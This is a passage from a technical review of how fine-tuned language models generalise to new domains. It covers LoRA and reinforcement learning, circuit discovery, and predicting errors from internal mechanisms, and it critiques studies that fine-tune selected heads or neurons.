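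A compromise that takes less compute is to generate answers once from the original model, keep the correct ones and use them for supervised fine-tuning. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, each correct answer takes four attempts on average. The team can reuse those answers in every training pass, though they don't update as the model changes. Masking tokens in existing solutions to which the model assigns low probability requires no generation, and the low-perplexity study reports similar benefits from it.

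### Whether better retention means better transfer

The studies in this table measured different things outside the training data. "New skill" means the task the model trained on, in the training domain or one close to it.

| Study | Method | New skill | Retention | Transfer to unseen domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biderman and colleagues | LoRA | Yes | Yes | No |
| *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* | LoRA | Yes | Yes | No |
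| Thinking Machines | LoRA | Yes | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Learning rate, TALR, averaging | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wortsman and colleagues | Averaging, for images | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of these studies measure retention, as defined here, but under other names. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* uses "out-of-distribution performance" to mean how well the model predicts its pretraining text, and the low-perplexity study describes its results on other tasks as "cross-domain generalization".

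The direct evidence on transfer is less encouraging for LoRA. Awadalla and colleagues found that it made no noticeable difference to robustness, and Ferrazzi and colleagues saw weak transfer to unseen datasets with LoRA. Kumar and colleagues improved transfer by training the output layer first, but they tested this on image classifiers rather than language models.

For reinforcement learning, the best-known evidence is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. In one of their tasks, a card game, a model must combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one test. Reinforcement learning improved results under the new rule, while imitation made them worse. This test measures transfer only across a narrow shift, because the game is the same apart from the changed rule. The researchers also found imitation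 useful as a first stage, because it taught the model the answer format that reinforcement learning needed.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) challenges that conclusion using the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. It attributes much of the failure to training with the same instructions every time, which lets the model ignore them. When the researchers varied the instructions, imitation generalised well to new ones. If this explanation is right, part of reinforcement learning's advantage came from a fault in the training data that a team could fix cheaply. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise treats generalisation from imitation as dependent on optimisation, data and the model's capability.

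Reinforcement learning does not ensure transfer either. Belcamino and colleagues' planning model still solved no problems in unseen domains after training with a verifier's reward, though it had first been trained by imitation. Keeping the KL divergence from the original model small preserves what that model could already do in a new domain, but any skill it lacked has to come from the training. A small divergence would therefore not have helped here unless the original model could already solve some of those problems.

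## Can a model's internal components predict how it will behave on new domains?

None of the methods so far requires knowing what a model's parts do. If a team knew which parts of its classifier produce correct labels for book reviews, it could check whether the classifier uses the same parts on airline reviews, and perhaps spot likely mistakes without any labelled airline reviews.

### Finding the parts behind an answer

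Many researchers study this question using a simple task called indirect object identification. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right.

Ablating an attention head shows whether the answer depends on it, but not what information the head supplies. Activation patching gives a more specific answer by copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, measure the effect in a way that also suits this task:

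1. Run the model on the original prompt $x$ and on an altered prompt $x'$, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John".
2. Measure the model's preference for "Mary" on each prompt, $m(z) = \log P(\text{Mary}\mid z) - \log P(\text{John}\mid z)$.
3. Run the model on $x'$ again, but overwrite one component's output with its value from $x$. Call the resulting preference $m_{\text{patched}}$.
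4. Calculate the share of the preference that the patch restores, $(m_{\text{patched}} - m(x')) / (m(x) - m(x'))$.

Suppose the preference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. If copying one head's output raises it to −1, that head restores a third of the 6-point drop. Ablation and patching are both causal interventions, because they change something inside the model and measure the effect.

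Patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's output between the two prompts by the gradient of the preference with respect to that output. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per example.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) describes circuit discovery as a search for the smallest set of components and connections that keeps the model's performance within a chosen margin when everything else is ablated. Sun counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, so researchers can't test every subset and have to approximate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a circuit in GPT-2 small made up of 26 attention heads in seven groups, including "name-mover" heads,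 which produce the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the repeated one.

The hypothesis relevant to domain generalisation is that the components that cause a model's correct answers in-domain will also indicate which of its answers are correct on other domains. This is plausible if the model solves the task the same way on every domain. But it could use different components on new text, or the same components could behave differently.

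### Shortcut heads that other heads build on

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) examined the internals of a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, the inference dataset on which BERT tends to learn the word-overlap shortcut. This model had partly overcome the shortcut. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off early in training, but its accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object rose only much later, to 86.7%.

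They searched for subnetworks, which are subsets of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers that reproduce its predictions. The search learns a number between 0 and 1 for each component, then rounds it to 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). It replaces the output of each removed component with that output's average over the training data and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds.

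With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 4% to 50% on one type of HANS pair, such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A subnetwork that did well on one type of pair could do badly on another. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed on almost every type of HANS pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

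One possible explanation is that the model contains competing subnetworks, some using the shortcut and others a better rule, and that it generalises when a subnetwork with a better rule determines its output. This explanation had fit the behaviour of small models trained on artificial tasks. It predicts that the competing subnetworks share few components, and that the model needs fewer components once it has switched to a compact general rule.

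Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite in both respects. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that didn't generalise at all. These nine were already present just before accuracy on HANS began to rise. As it rose, the smallest subnetwork that matched the full model on HANS became much larger, while the smallest that matched it on MNLI hardly changed in size.

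At least four of the nine heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, which is what a word-overlap shortcut needs. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine the heuristic core. If these heads only implemented the shortcut, removing them should help on HANS, but it mostly does the reverse:

| Ablated heads | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Clause after "if" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
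| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 37.6 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 41.1 |
| Three core heads from layers 2 to 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |

Without the three early heads, the model falls back almost completely on the shortcut for swapped pairs. To distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", a model first has to match the repeated words, and later heads can then compare their roles. The better rule therefore seems to build on the same simple features as the shortcut.

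The table also shows that a component's in-domain effect can be a poor guide to its effect on other data. The two heads that matter most for MNLI, in layers 8 and 10, hardly affect the swapped pairs. The head in layer 4 contributes 41 points on those pairs but less than half a point on MNLI, so ranking heads by ablating them on MNLI would place it well down the list.

### What this means for pruning

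Teams prune models (remove parts of them) to save memory and computation. In these experiments, in-domain accuracy was a poor guide to how much could safely be removed. No subnetwork missing more than 30% of the model's components generalised as well as the full model, even though accuracy on MNLI fell slowly. A team that prunes until its in-domain score starts to drop may already have removed the heads that correct the shortcut.

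Removing heads that seem to carry a shortcut is risky for the same reason, though it can help in particular cases. Ablating the core head in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by 8 points and lowered it on MNLI by about 2 points. But the head's attention pattern did not clearly distinguish it in advance, so a team would need examples like those in HANS to discover the benefit.

Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results for paraphrase detection, and in RoBERTa and GPT-2. They warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may generalise differently.

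### Rules that need two layers

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, are a clearer example of one head building on another. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head helps the model predict "C". In the simplest case, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "C" holds a record that "B" came before it. At the second "B", the later head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "C".

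In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small attention-only transformers on random sequences that each contained a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. They then tested the models on segments of 25 tokens, drawn from a different distribution. At first, a two-layer model learned only which tokens were common, and this helped in-domain but not on the new sequences. Later, its errors on both kinds of sequence fell abruptly, just as the output of its first layer came to match what its second layer reads. A one-layer model never learned more than which tokens were common.

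The copying rule works on unfamiliar sequences because it depends on whether two tokens match, not on which tokens they are. But the model learned it only from varied data. When the training sequences drew on fewer than about 740 different segments, the model did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, although it could memorise the segments if there were few enough.

Generalisation here depends on a connection between two heads, and neither head can produce it alone. Finding a previous-token head in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model can copy new sequences. Song and colleagues also found signs of a similar structure in pretrained models of up to 70 billion parameters, though many heads in these models could be involved.

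### Predicting which answers are right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the hypothesis on individual answers. For each answer from Llama 3 8B Instruct, they tried to predict whether it was correct. They used five tasks:

- completing a sentence with the name that isn't repeated;
- deciding whether a price lies within a given range;
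- naming the country a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU);
- obeying an instruction to withhold knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

The better method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a guess about the steps the model takes. For the names task, the guess is that the model works out whether the first or second name is repeated, then gives the other. An optimisation procedure uses prompts that the model answers correctly to find the directions in the residual stream that hold this intermediate value.

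To judge a new prompt, the method copies its intermediate value into the model's runs on those known prompts. Suppose the second name is repeated in the new prompt, and a known prompt contains Anna and Ben, with Anna repeated. The model would normally answer "Ben", but after the copy it should answer "Anna". If $k$ known prompts have expected answers $y_i$ and the model gives $\hat{y}_i$ after the copy, the score is

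$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

A high score means the new prompt produced a clear intermediate value that the rest of the model can use. A low score suggests the model reached its answer some other way, so the method predicts a mistake.

The other method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read the intermediate value ("first" or "second") from the same directions. It then uses the classifier's certainty to predict whether the model's answer is right. This avoids the $k$ extra runs.

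Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives, confidence scores and correctness probes. Confidence scores use the probability the model gives to its own answer. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's internal vectors, here at the last token of the prompt.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one change of domain for each task, with the in-domain AUC before the arrow and the new-domain AUC after it. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions in each case, which slightly favours that method.

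| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Exam questions: misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
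| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

The probe averages 0.88 in-domain, close to counterfactual simulation's 0.90, but after the changes the probe falls to 0.69 while simulation falls only to 0.87. Simulation was best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tested.

The causal features, which they credit for this advantage, explain only part of it. When they moved the correctness probe to the causal directions, its average on these five changes rose from 0.69 to 0.75, about a third of the way to simulation's 0.87. Value probing also reads the causal directions, and it averaged only 0.69. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from running the intervention on each new prompt.

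Confidence scores did about as well as simulation when the change was mild. In the city task, the prompt included two solved examples from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, accuracy fell by only one point, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the AUC for confidence dropped to 0.74 while the AUC for simulation stayed at 0.93.

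The method needs a correct idea of how the model solves the task, which is easiest to get when the task is simple. A short program could pick out the name that isn't repeated, so an AUC of 1.00 on that task has little practical value. Predictions would be more useful for exam questions, but the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer, and simulation's lead was small.

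The domain changes were also narrow. Huang and colleagues kept the steps needed to solve each task the same and changed only details such as spelling, language or format. A broader change, such as moving from book reviews to airline reviews, can also affect which words express an opinion.

### The same circuit in words and digits

De Varda and colleagues used a test that takes less effort and doesn't require guessing the model's steps. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same sums in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87% of the sums in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

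For each model, the researchers used attribution patching to find the 1% of neurons that mattered most for sums in digits, then measured how much each worded sum relied on those neurons. Almost every model relied on them more for the worded sums it got right, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Patching the neurons directly gave a similar result, and the effect was much stronger than for randomly chosen neurons.

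The test predicts failure better than success. When a sum written in words hardly engaged these neurons, the model almost always got it wrong. When the sum did engage them, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed, perhaps because another step went wrong, such as reading the number words.

The circuit also predicts better when it is identified from correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons identified from sums the model got right predicted its English results with a correlation of 0.38, compared with −0.05 for neurons identified from sums it got wrong.

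The simplest competing measure was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy explained 12% of the variation in correctness in English, 20% in Spanish and 11% in Italian, compared with 11%, 5% and 6% for the circuit measure. Entropy also takes very little compute, so it is a good first choice for a team that only wants to flag likely errors. The circuit measure still added some information in all three languages.

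Similar methods can also compare whole models or types of problem. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that ranking 48 image classifiers by how similar their circuits were across domains gave a correlation of 0.88 with their accuracy on new domains. Sun found that Gemma 2 2B uses rather different circuits for addition depending on whether the longer number comes first or second. Its accuracy on the two orders can differ by more than 20 points, even though the sum is the same.

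Researchers still disagree about how far circuits transfer to new inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits failed to transfer in either direction between the names task and a version with letters in place of the names, in all three models tested. These pairs of circuits still shared 30% to 48% of their connections, compared with 58% for circuits found from two halves of the same data. Overlap alone therefore does not guarantee that a circuit will work on new inputs.

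A circuit found from a single example can fail on another, even within the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a case in GPT-2 where swapping the circuits of two such examples reversed the model's preference from the right answer to the wrong one. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did almost as well on other input conditions as on the ones they were found on, and sometimes better. Part of the disagreement may come from how much data each circuit is based on and how different the new inputs are.

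### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked about whole models instead of single answers. They trained 270 tiny transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training data fitted two rules. A model could check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or that the brackets are properly nested. Only the test strings separate the two:

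| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Used for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| ((() | No | No | Training |
| ))(( | Yes | No | Testing on new data |

All the models scored at least 99% on held-out strings like those in training. On the new strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Some one-layer models used only the first bracket, a shortcut they didn't use on the training data.

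The researchers then looked for attention heads that, on data like the training data, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. The nesting rule depends on this distinction. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

The head also helped to predict the rule in models left out of the analysis, with an AUC of 0.85. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did better, with an AUC of 0.95. But for combinations of settings that the predictor had never seen, the settings' AUC was only 0.54, barely better than chance, while the head's was 0.73.

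Li and colleagues next replaced all the attention patterns with uniform attention. In-domain accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on the new strings often changed a lot. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the lost attention patterns on familiar data but are less reliable on new data.

Some of the heads that predicted rule-following worked against it. One type, called sign-matching heads, was more common in models that followed the nesting rule, yet ablating these heads made those models follow it better. This result holds only for heads that show the sign-matching pattern on the new strings. A team could not identify those in advance, but it could identify sign-matching heads from in-domain data. Ablating the heads found that way tended to reduce accuracy on new strings, as expected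 if they support the rule.

A second experiment used 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. Given "The pilot who doesn't fly does cook", a model that has learned the grammar produces "Does the pilot who doesn't fly cook?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". Attention heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which rule a model followed, with an AUC of 0.76, but ablating these heads changed the model's behaviour on new sentences by less than one point on average.

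### Why both results can hold

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li and colleagues found features that predict behaviour without helping to produce it. These results are compatible because the two groups predicted different things.

A signal can predict which of a single model's answers are right only if it differs between right and wrong answers. An intermediate value that the answer depends on is a good candidate, because an error in that value usually leads to a wrong answer. A head that is merely typical of models that learn the nesting rule is present for every input, so its presence can't show which answers are wrong.

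A signal can predict which rule a model has learned if it differs between models that have learned different rules. It can be a by-product of learning the rule, even if removing it wouldn't change how the model behaves. Similarly, doctors use a rash to diagnose measles, although the rash doesn't cause the infection.

Causal importance isn't enough to predict whether a single answer is correct either. Huang and colleagues found that some vectors in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

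The studies disagree about how far to trust in-domain ablation. In Li and colleagues' models, it was a poor guide to which parts matter on new data, and the heuristic core shows the same problem in a pretrained language model. Huang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by intervening again on every new prompt. Their method therefore needs unlabelled text from the target domain, while Li and colleagues' prediction uses only source data.

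However, Li and colleagues needed many models and a test that separates the rules to learn which attention patterns go with which rule. A team with one fine-tuned classifier has neither, and can't look up the right heads in a published study. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared heads that attend to the previous token in small models trained on the same data from different random starting points. These heads appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, but their positions varied, so a team would have to locate them again in each new model, including when it uses a circuit to choose which parts to fine-tune.

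## Does fine-tuning only selected heads or neurons generalise better?

Researchers who have found the heads or neurons a model uses for a task could train only those and freeze the rest. This might improve performance on a new domain, because the frozen parts can't learn patterns that hold only in the training data. But training any other small set of heads or neurons might help just as much.

### Choosing layers by the type of shift

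The idea of fine-tuning only part of a model became well known through work on image classifiers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained models on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned a single block of layers on a small labelled sample from the target domain, such as 1,000 corrupted photographs. This method, which they call surgical fine-tuning, is a form of supervised adaptation because it needs labels from the target domain.

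The best block to fine-tune depended on what had changed between the domains. The table gives accuracy on the target domain for one example of each type of shift.

| What changes | Example | Best part to train | Whole model trained | Best part trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Photographs with noise or blur | First block | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Features | Different kinds of vegetable in the class "vegetables" | Middle block | 79.3 | 81.2 |
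| Output | Each label replaced by another | Last layer | 85.9 | 93.8 |

A two-layer network shows why the best layer to tune depends on how the domain changes. Suppose the network computes $v^\top \phi(Bx)$, which adds a nonlinear function $\phi$ to Kumar and colleagues' model with features $Bx$ and output layer $v$. If every target input is a distorted copy $Ax$ of a source input $x$, and $A$ is invertible, then replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the distortion exactly. If the inputs stay the same but every correct answer is $t$ times as large, multiplying $v$ by $t$ is enough. In each case, changing only the other layer may not work.

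Full fine-tuning can make the same corrections, but with few target examples it also changes layers that were already right. Lee and colleagues proved that in some cases training only the first layer removes all the error on the target, while full fine-tuning never does. Under full fine-tuning, the output layer adjusts to the few examples available and stops matching the features of inputs that those examples don't cover. In Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion, full fine-tuning also leaves the two layers mismatched, but the cause is a random output layer at the start of training. The advantage of training one block shrank as the number of target examples grew.

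This is harder to apply to text. Moving from book reviews to airline reviews changes the vocabulary, the things people complain about and perhaps the share of reviews that are complaints, so it isn't obvious which block to train. Researchers working on language models have therefore mostly searched for individual heads or neurons that matter for the task.

### Why the comparison should be with random components

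Suppose a team trains 60 chosen heads on book reviews, and the model does better on airline reviews than after full fine-tuning. The improvement may come simply from training fewer parameters, which limits how far the model can move from its pretrained state. Training 60 random heads would also limit this. To show that the choice of heads matters, the team would have to show that the chosen heads outperform an equal number of random ones. A claim about domain generalisation would also require making that comparison on a domain left out of training.

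Selected components often perform only slightly better than random ones. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) describes a way to choose heads in a model that controls a robot. In a test of how well the heads' outputs identify a task, the best 20 heads reached 86.75% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for 20 random heads and 83.5% for all 144 heads.

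*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) includes a similar comparison for Soteria, a method that changes the heads responsible for harmful answers. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, changing random heads reduced one Llama model's harmful-output score from 0.44 to 0.29. Soteria reduced it significantly more, so the choice of heads mattered in this case, but comparing Soteria only with the original model would have exaggerated how much. Neither study tests transfer to a new domain.

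### Training a sentiment circuit on a new language

In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) used circuit discovery to choose which attention heads to train. Their main model, Llama 3.2 1B, could already label the sentiment of Indonesian texts. They wanted it to do the same in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, four related languages with little labelled data.

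Activation patching needs an altered copy of each prompt, which is difficult to write for ordinary reviews. Their method compares each head with its own average instead:

1. Average the output of each head $s$ over 75 Indonesian examples, with equal numbers for each label. Call the average $\mu(s)$.
2. For another text $x$, subtract this average from the head's actual output, $\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s)$. Trace the difference through the network to find how much it adds to the score of each label $y$. Call this $\beta_s(y)$.
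3. Compare the head's contribution to the correct label $c$ with its average contribution to the other $K-1$ labels:

$$R(s) = \beta_s(c) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y \neq c} \beta_s(y)$$

4. Keep the highest-scoring heads, then search for earlier heads that feed useful information to them. Do this for three rounds in all.
5. Remove heads that the circuit can do without.

Suppose a head adds 0.6 to "positive", 0.1 to "neutral" and −0.3 to "negative" on a favourable review. Its relevance score is its contribution to the correct label minus the average of its contributions to the other two, which is 0.6 − (−0.1) = 0.7. A head that pushes equally hard towards a wrong label gets a negative score. An older version of the method measured only the size of the contribution, so it could have selected both heads.

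The final circuit contained an average of 63 of the model's 512 heads. Nur'aini and colleagues trained only these heads and the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream before it enters other layers. They froze the feed-forward layers, the token vectors, the output layer and all the other heads. They used 25, 50, 75 or 100 labelled examples for each language.

They also trained three other sets with the same number of heads: random heads from outside the circuit, the heads with the lowest scores, and heads with scores near zero. In the table, "transfer" is accuracy on the new languages. "Source" is accuracy on Indonesian sentiment and "topic" is accuracy at sorting Indonesian texts by topic; both measure retention. The 3B columns are for a larger model from the same family.

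| Parts trained | Transfer, 1B | Source, 1B | Topic, 1B | Transfer, 3B | Topic, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8 | 73.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 | 20.0 |
| Circuit | 54.4 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 68.5 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 53.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | 58.7 | 70.3 |
| Lowest-scoring heads | 53.2 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| Near-zero heads | 50.5 | 65.5 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 45.3 |
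| LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 48.5 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
| Whole model | 55.3 | 62.4 | 12.2 | 60.1 | 5.0 |

The choice of heads made little difference to transfer. In the smaller model, training the circuit scored 0.8 points higher on average than training random heads. In the larger model the two tied, and training the lowest-scoring heads did slightly better than both. These figures are averages, and on Acehnese, training the circuit lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 50.0%.

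### Editing and recruitment

Nur'aini and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training a few heads could teach a model a new language. Editing adjusts heads that already do the task, while recruitment trains heads that previously contributed little to the task to perform it.

The two sets of heads start out with different roles. In the larger model, ablating the circuit removed 54% of the accuracy on Indonesian sentiment, while ablating the random heads removed 4%. Yet training either set gave the same accuracy on the new languages, so a head's importance for the source task was a poor guide to how useful it would be to train.

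Nur'aini and colleagues caution that choosing random heads outside the circuit isn't a separate selection rule, because it requires finding the circuit first. This matters less than it seems, because the circuit makes up only 12% of the heads in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, so a plain random draw would consist mostly of heads outside it.

The stronger argument for training the circuit is that it reduces performance on other tasks less. On a related task, recognising emotions in Indonesian tweets, the 1B model scored 41.3 before fine-tuning. It scored 40.2 after training the circuit, compared with 36.1 for random heads, 32.9 for the lowest-scoring heads and 6.1 for the whole model. In the larger model, training the circuit scored 3.3 points higher than training random heads, but LoRA scored higher than both.

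The topic scores are harder to interpret. The model scored 51.3 before training, so LoRA lowered the score by about 3 points, to 48.5, and training the circuit raised it by 18, to 69.3. Training the lowest-scoring heads added just as much. Perhaps sentiment training taught the model to reply with a single label, which helps with any classification task. The larger model's transfer score before training was 30% on a task with three labels, which also suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

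The circuit's advantage over LoRA and full fine-tuning could be much smaller in practice, because Nur'aini and colleagues say they didn't tune the settings for each method. All the methods used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and between 10 and 35 training steps. That rate may have been too low for LoRA and too high for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and here LoRA barely changed the 1B model. For full fine-tuning, the rate is ten times the larger of the two that Lin and colleagues tested, and even that one caused severe forgetting. The comparison with other heads is fairer, because those runs trained the same number of heads in the same way.

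A second test used XNLI, a set of natural language inference problems in many languages. The researchers first trained the models on the task in English, then on a few examples in Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish or Chinese. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 62.6 before the second stage, 63.5 after training the circuit and 64.5 on average after training heads outside it. Full fine-tuning lowered the score to 39.5, close to the 33 expected from guessing, which again suggests an unsuitable learning rate.

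These experiments measure adaptation, because the model trains on labelled examples from every language used to test transfer. Training on Javanese and testing on Buginese would have tested generalisation with the same data.

### Neurons for translating several domains

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, tested translation models on domains left out of training. For German to English, they trained on texts about computing, law and medicine and on film subtitles, and tested on the Koran. For Chinese, they trained on educational texts, speech and theses, and tested on science and microblogs.

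They chose neurons in two steps. The first estimates how much each neuron matters for translation in a domain $d$:

$$I_j^{(d)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|A_j^{(d)} \cdot G_j^{(d)}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $A_j^{(d)}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $G_j^{(d)}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Their product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were ablated, using the same approximation as attribution patching. For example, if the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated change is 0.2. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it.

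The second step sorts the importance scores into bins, such as "low" and "high", and calculates how much a neuron's bin reveals about the domain of the text:

$$\mathrm{MI}_j = \sum_i \sum_d p(i,d)\,\log\frac{p(i,d)}{p(i)\,p(d)}$$

This is the mutual information between the bin $i$ and the domain $d$. Jiang and colleagues train the 1% of neurons with the highest values. They call these neurons "consensus-aligned" and say they capture translation mechanisms that don't vary between domains.

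High mutual information, however, indicates the opposite. Suppose half of the texts are legal and half are medical:

| Neuron | Importance on legal texts | Importance on medical texts | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Always high | Always high | 0 bits |
| B | Always high | Always low | 1 bit |

Neuron A is equally important in both domains, so knowing its importance doesn't help identify a text's domain. The method would choose neuron B, because its importance identifies the domain perfectly.

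To exclude neurons tied to one domain, Jiang and colleagues also require the mutual information to be high in every domain. But their formula sums over domains, so it gives each neuron one value rather than one per domain. Even if we calculate a separate term for each domain, neuron B still passes, because its importance identifies legal and medical texts equally well. A rule for selecting invariant neurons would keep those with high importance in every domain and low mutual information.

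The method could still work for a different reason. Neurons whose importance varies between domains may be the ones that most need to change. Jiang and colleagues tried leaving out each step with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores here are BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference translation, averaged over the four German training domains:

| Neurons trained | BLEU |
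| --- | --- |
| None | 44.3 |
| Random | 43.2 |
| Most important for translation | 43.4 |
| Highest mutual information, without the importance step | 45.0 |
| Both steps | 51.1 |

Training the neurons that mattered most for translation was no better than training random ones. Similarly, in the sentiment circuit, a head's importance for the source task was a weak predictor of whether training it would help. Most of the benefit depends on the mutual-information step, even though the stated reason for using it appears to be wrong. This comparison covers only training domains, so it doesn't show which step helps on unseen ones.

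### Results on the unseen domains

For the full method, Jiang and colleagues do report a comparison with random neurons on unseen domains. These are the BLEU scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Parts trained | Koran | Science | Microblogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.3 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Selected neurons | 20.9 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
| Random neurons | 20.6 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| LoRA | 18.8 | 17.9 | 21.7 |
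| Whole model | 21.0 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

On the Koran, fine-tuning only the selected neurons beat fine-tuning random ones by just 0.3 points, and full fine-tuning did about as well. On the two Chinese domains, the selected neurons beat random ones by 4.7 and 7.1 points, which is the best evidence so far that choosing which components to train can improve domain generalisation. On Llama 2 7B, the selected neurons also clearly beat random ones on all three unseen domains, including by 4.6 points on the Koran.

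Part of the selected neurons' lead over random neurons comes from how badly the random ones did. Training random neurons made the model worse on both Chinese domains than leaving it untrained, so the selected neurons' gains over the untrained model are smaller than that lead, at 3.5 and 5.0 points. With Llama 2 7B, training random neurons lowered the score on computing texts from 38.7 to 25.5, even though the training data included such texts. A drop this large in a training domain may mean that the training settings were unsuitable. Jiang and colleagues also report only one random result for each model and domain, so readers cannot tell how much the scores vary between random selections of neurons.

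LoRA came within 1.0 point of the selected neurons on science and 0.4 points on microblogs. It trained 42 million parameters, while the selected neurons have 146 million. LoRA trained on 10,000 examples and the neurons on 2,000, although the neuron method used all 10,000 to choose which neurons to train.

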